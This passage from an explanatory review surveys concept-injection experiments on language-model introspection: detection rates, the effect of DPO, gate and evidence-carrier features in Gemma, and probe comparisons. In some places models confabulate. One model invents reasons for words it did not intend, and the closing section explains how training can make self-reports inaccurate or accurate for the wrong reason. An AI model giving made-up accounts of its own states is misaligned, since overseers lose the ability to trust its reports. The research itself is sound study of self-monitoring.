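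The model's success depends heavily on the prompt. When Lindsey asked the model whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, only 2 of 50 replies suggested awareness of the injected concept.

Another experiment tested whether models use their earlier activations to judge whether they intended a reply. Lindsey wrote a random word into the conversation as the model's own reply, then asked whether it had meant to say that. Opus 4.1 usually called the word an accident. If Lindsey had injected the word's concept before the word appeared, the model more often accepted the word as intentional and sometimes invented a reason for it. Injecting the concept after the word had no such effect. So the model's answer depended partly on its activations before the word, not only on the text. The injection affected the answer most at a layer just over halfway through the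 model, while detection of injected concepts worked best about two-thirds of the way through, so the two abilities probably use different mechanisms.

### The stage at which detection appears

Lindsey also tested some base models, which had only been pretrained. They often claimed to detect thoughts in control trials, and none did better than chance overall. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Macar, Yang and colleagues, including Lindsey, investigated this in open models. The base version of Gemma3-27B claimed to detect a thought in 42.3% of control trials and in 39.5–41.7% of trials with an injection at low to moderate strength, so its answers were no use for telling whether a thought had been injected.

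The developers of OLMo-3.1-32B have released a checkpoint from each stage of its training. After pretraining the model, they used supervised fine-tuning, in which it imitates example replies. They then used *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), in which it learns from pairs of replies to the same prompt, one of them preferred. They finished with reinforcement learning.

Supervised fine-tuning left the model with a high rate of false positives and no ability to tell the two kinds of trial apart. The checkpoint after DPO was the first to combine nearly 0% false positives with a moderate rate of detection. For each pair of replies, DPO minimises

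*L* = −ln *S*(β[ln(π(*y*₊)/π₀(*y*₊)) − ln(π(*y*₋)/π₀(*y*₋))]).

Here π(*y*₊) and π(*y*₋) are the probabilities the model gives to the preferred and rejected replies, and π₀ denotes the corresponding probabilities from a reference copy saved before this stage. β is a constant, and *S*(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˣ). The loss falls as the preferred reply becomes more probable relative to the rejected one.

To find out which part of this matters, Macar and colleagues did short runs of additional training on 5,000 pairs, usually starting from the checkpoint after supervised fine-tuning. The score is the detection rate minus the false-positive rate, in percentage points.

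| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| Released checkpoint after supervised fine-tuning | −11.5 |
| Released checkpoint after DPO | +9.8 |
| DPO on 5,000 pairs | +14.4 |
| DPO without the reference copy | +12.8 |
| DPO directly on the base model | +8.4 |
| Imitating the preferred replies only | −13.5 |
| Imitating them with a penalty for drifting from the starting model | −15.6 |
| DPO with shuffled preferences | +0.6 |
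| DPO with reversed preferences | −21.8 |

The comparison between good and bad replies seems to matter most. Imitating the good ones isn't enough, and the reference copy isn't necessary. The subject of the replies matters much less. Training on any one subject area produced some ability to tell the trials apart, and leaving any one out did not remove it, so the model doesn't seem to have learned detection from examples about a particular subject. Macar and colleagues did not determine how learning from such comparisons changes the model internally.

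Post-training helps, but it also teaches models to deny having thoughts or internal states, which seems to suppress some accurate reports as well as false ones.

### How Gemma detects an injection

Lindsey suggested that models might have a mechanism that responds when activations differ from what would be expected in context. Nobody injects concepts into a model during ordinary training, so such a mechanism would have had to develop for another purpose.

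Macar and colleagues looked for a mechanism in the chat version of Gemma3-27B, which detected about 39% of injections at the setting they used. They analysed its feed-forward blocks with *transcoders*, which resemble sparse autoencoders but reproduce a block's output from its input, and so show which features the block computes.

Two kinds of feature were important. *Gate* features, in later layers, push the model towards answering "no". The leading gate is most active when there is no injection and becomes less active as the injection gets stronger. *Evidence carriers*, mostly in earlier layers, become more active as the injection gets stronger and suppress the gates. Each carrier responds to particular directions. Some are specific, such as features for geological terms that respond to an injection of "granite", while others respond to interjections or changes of subject in informal text.

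A simple formula shows how this could work. If an injection has strength *s* along some direction, and a negative *s* means the opposite direction, two carriers could suppress a gate so that its activity is

*g* = max(0, 4 − max(0, *s*) − max(0, −*s*)).

Without an injection, *g* is 4 and the model outputs "no". At a strength of 3 or −3, *g* is 1, so the model can output "yes". A single weighted sum couldn't do this, because if a push one way raised it, the opposite push would lower it. Macar and colleagues tested this on pairs of concepts that the model detected easily, injecting the difference between the two in both directions. In 23.3% of pairs, both directions triggered detection, which should never happen if every "yes" came from a push along one direction.

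They also altered the features directly. When they set the leading gates back to their values from control trials, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they gave the gates their values from injected trials but injected nothing, the model claimed to detect a thought up to 25.1% of the time. Setting the evidence carriers back to their control values roughly doubled the leading gate's activity, but no small group of the hundreds of thousands of carriers had much effect on detection.

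Identifying the concept seems to rely mostly on components other than the gates. Macar and colleagues started the model's reply with a claim that it had detected a thought, then let it name the concept. The model named the concept correctly 57.7% of the time, and 46.2% of the time after they reset the gates.

The leading gate responded much more weakly to injections in the base model than in the chat model, and Macar and colleagues take this as a sign that post-training develops the gates. But they found the gate by studying the chat model, so their method, like the progress measures for grokking, could miss a different mechanism that the base model used.

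### Noticing something without knowing what

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Neither model reported detecting a thought in control trials, but Qwen had only 30 of these trials and Llama had 50. In injected trials, Qwen detected a thought 53.9% of the time at the best layer, but named the right concept at most 13.9% of the time at any layer. For Llama, the figures were 31.7% and 12.9%.

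Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses about the injected concept, 74.8% were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess. If the models had partial access to the concept, their wrong guesses should at least be related to it. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual, then guess a common, concrete word unless the injection has pushed them towards the right one.

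Three further results support this. Putting the concept word into the conversation beforehand helped Qwen identify the concept more than it helped Qwen detect the injection, at every layer. When the researchers stopped the injection before Qwen began its reply, detection hardly changed, but Qwen mentioned the right concept much less often if the injection had been in a middle or late layer. Wrong guesses came about 12 words into Qwen's replies, and right ones came about 15 to 43 words in, depending on the layer.

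The detector is more sensitive to some concepts than to others, however. Gemma detected an injection of "trees" 97% of the time but never detected one of "monuments". The injected concept therefore affects whether the detector responds, but the response may carry very little information about that concept.

Lederman and Mahowald's controls also weaken the evidence for detection at some layers. At many layers, Qwen reported an injection into another model as often as it reported one into itself. Even at one of the better settings, it reported 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and 16.3% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Both rates were lower than its rate of reporting thoughts injected into itself at the same layers, so the researchers think some real detection remains.

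Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) are more sceptical in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, which sets two conditions for introspection. A model must have privileged access, meaning that its report uses information that isn't available from the input alone. It must also represent something about its own representations, such as "my normal state has changed". An unusual state that merely leads the model to say "yes" doesn't meet this second condition.

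The researchers first had models learn from examples in the prompt to predict labels derived from the models' own activations. A simple classifier given only the initial embeddings of the input words did about as well, so these experiments don't establish that the models had privileged access to their internal states. When the researchers chose labels unrelated to the meaning of the text, the models' accuracy fell almost to what they would have achieved by always giving the more common label.

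Concept injection passes the test of privileged access, because the text is the same with and without the injection. To test whether models recognise an injection in particular, Singh and colleagues added a "gaslight" condition. They injected nothing, but the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B had reproduced Lindsey's result with few false positives in ordinary control trials, but they often reported an injection in the gaslight trials. When the researchers offered "a manipulation of the text" as a third answer, Llama did little better than chance, and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

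This is good evidence that the reports respond to unusual states in general. It is weaker evidence that they aren't about internal states at all, because a prompt about an obsession with bread also changes a model's activations. A report could be correct that the model's state is unusual but wrong about the cause. Singh and colleagues accept that a genuine self-monitor might detect its own state without identifying where that state came from. They also point out that a rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever activations were large enough would detect many injections but wouldn't count as introspection.

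The circuit in Gemma is more complicated than such a rule, but complexity doesn't meet their second condition. Lederman and Mahowald found a more serious limitation for redescription. These models mostly report that something is there and often can't identify it, whereas a person can describe knowledge at level E2/3.

### Asking where instead of whether

Yes-or-no questions are particularly unreliable for small models. In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) measured how much injections raised the score of "yes" over "no" in Llama-3.1-8B, both for a question about injected thoughts and for unrelated questions, such as whether the Moon is made of green cheese. Across 40 combinations of layer and injection strength, the two effects were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.999.

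They therefore injected a concept into one of several numbered sentences and asked the model which one, a question that a general push towards "yes" can't help it answer. By this test, the ability appears well before preference training. Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026), in *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, gave models two sentences and disturbed the activations of one by randomly setting some to zero or by adding random noise. These disturbances have no meaning, so they can't steer a model towards a related word. The base version of OLMo-3.1-32B was already better than chance at finding the disturbed sentence, and every later training stage was over 95% accurate.

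In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) compared what a probe could read with what the model answered. They used nine sentences and the 32-billion-weight version of OLMo 3. They tested whether the probe could identify the altered sentence from the model's activations just before the model answered.

| Checkpoint | Probe's accuracy | Model's accuracy |
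|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

Guessing would be right 11.1% of the time. The probe could easily read the information from the activations very early in pretraining, long before the model could report it. The comparison favours the probe, which trained on 288 labelled examples while the model had none in its prompt. The gap also depends on the injection layer. When Rubin and colleagues injected at layer 6 instead of layer 0, the finished base model was right only 37.7% of the time.

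The probe was 37.2% accurate even before the network was trained, compared with 11.3% when the researchers shuffled the labels. Even with random weights, attention carries some trace of the altered sentence to later positions. A model that reports the location may therefore have learned only to read this trace, rather than to inspect its own computation more generally.

The results in the table look a little like redescription, since information already in the system later became available for reports. But the information was about an event in the current prompt, not a skill that the model had mastered, and the results don't show that the information's format changed. The probe could already extract it with a weighted sum at the early checkpoint, so later layers may have just learned to use it, as in Abrahamsen's account of Paloma.

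### Training models to introspect

Hahami and colleagues also trained models directly on this task. They injected concepts into one of ten sentences at randomly chosen layers and rewarded the models for giving that sentence's number. They then tested the models on a different task, identifying which of two sentences had received the stronger injection. The table shows averages over many layers and strengths for one version of the training.

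| Model | Finding the sentence, before → after | Finding the stronger injection, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-1B | 9.6% → 60.6% | 30.2% → 47.8% |
| Llama-3B | 14.4% → 34.7% | 41.6% → 42.5% |
| Llama-8B | 16.8% → 28.3% | 44.1% → 48.1% |
| Chance | 10% | 50% |

The smallest model clearly learned to find the altered sentence, but the evidence that it learned a more general skill is much weaker. Hahami and colleagues emphasise that another version of the training, in which the model also had to name the concept, raised its score on the stronger injection to 52.2%. This 22-point gain only brought the model from well below chance to about chance. The averages may hide some real transfer, since at the best combination of layer and strength its score rose from 49.9% to 100%.

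Training on random directions instead of concepts raised Llama-1B's accuracy at finding the altered sentence only to 14.9%. Injecting at a single fixed layer during training raised it to 28.2%. So the model learns something that works across layers, but what it learns depends on the kind of injection used in training. Since a probe can find traces of an altered sentence even in a random network, the training may mainly connect these traces to the answer.

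Macar and colleagues used much less training to improve Gemma's reports. They added one vector to a layer's activations and trained it so that the model would report injections correctly. Detection of concepts not used in training rose by 74.7 percentage points, with no false positives. Because the same layers remained important, Macar and colleagues think the vector strengthens an existing ability rather than creating a new one.

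### New detector, recoded state or stricter threshold?

Preference training might build a new detector, recode existing information so that the model can report it, or just make the model less likely to say yes. The last change can explain the results if injections have different effects for different concepts, because a model that couldn't tell two kinds of trial apart could then start to do so just by becoming less likely to say yes.

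Let *d* be the model's score for "yes" minus its score for "no", so the model says "yes" with probability 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᵈ). Suppose an injection raises *d* by 4 for half the concepts and lowers it by 4 for the other half. The table shows what happens if training changes only *d* in control trials.

| *d* in control trials | "Yes" in control trials | "Yes" in injected trials | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
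| 2 | 88% | 56% | −32 |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| −5 | 0.7% | 13.5% | +13 |

The injections have the same effects on *d* in all three rows, yet the model's score goes from negative to positive with almost no false positives. Macar and colleagues found the same pattern between supervised fine-tuning and DPO, so a change of threshold could explain much of their result. Incoherent replies might also have contributed to their negative scores, since injections can make replies incoherent and Macar and colleagues counted such replies as failures to detect.

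The same reasoning weakens Lindsey's control with unrelated questions. If a model gives "no" a much higher score than "yes", a push of 4 towards "yes" won't change its answer. Lederman and Mahowald compared the scores instead, which is more informative. For the question about injected thoughts, injections often multiplied the odds of "yes" over "no" by 10 to 1,000 in the middle layers, even in trials where the model's final answer was no. For unrelated questions, injections lowered those odds. Large models therefore seem to have a signal specific to the question about injected thoughts, unlike the small Llama model that Hahami and colleagues tested.

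Other evidence also partly supports a threshold explanation. In an experiment that used noise instead of concepts, Fornasiere and colleagues found that DPO made OLMo more reluctant to say yes when uncertain but no less sensitive to the noise. But the weaker gate in Gemma's base model suggests that post-training changes more than the final preference for "no". Most likely, preference training builds or strengthens gates that respond to evidence already present in the model, and also makes "no" the default answer. None of the experiments shows the evidence itself changing format, as redescription would require.

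Researchers could test this on OLMo by lowering the score for "yes" by a fixed amount at the checkpoint after supervised fine-tuning. If the model then detected the same concepts as it does after DPO, a new threshold would be enough to explain the change. If it didn't, they could copy the feed-forward blocks from the DPO checkpoint into the earlier one, as Dahiya and Blondin did with an attention head, to see whether the gates were the missing part. To look for recoding, they would also need to check whether probes trained on some concepts became better at detecting other concepts.

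### Could accurate reports become inaccurate?

How reliably a model reports its internal states can depend on its post-training. Lindsey compared the released Claude models with "helpful-only" versions, which had the same pretraining but different post-training designed to minimise refusals. The released models almost never reported a thought when there was none, while some of the helpful-only versions often did.

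Later training could make accurate reports less accurate, for example by changing the threshold. In the example above, raising *d* in control trials from −5 to 0 would increase false positives from 0.7% to 50% and reduce the score to zero, even though the injections still had the same effects. Training could also change the code that the evidence carriers read. The carriers are part of the network, so unlike a frozen probe, they can change along with the code. But nothing makes them match the new code unless training rewards accurate reports or something else that depends on the same features.

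A third risk is that a model's reports are accurate for the wrong reason. Tang and colleagues, cited by Rubin and colleagues, found that a model can report an internal signal accurately by relying on other information that happens to correlate with it. If later training breaks that correlation, the reports will become wrong even though the signal is still there. Tang and colleagues found that training on direct interventions reduced this reliance.

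Anyone who relies on a model's reports would therefore have to retest them after each update, using known injections, control trials and prompts like those of Singh and colleagues. Asking the model whether its reports are still accurate would not be enough, because the same training could have changed that answer too.
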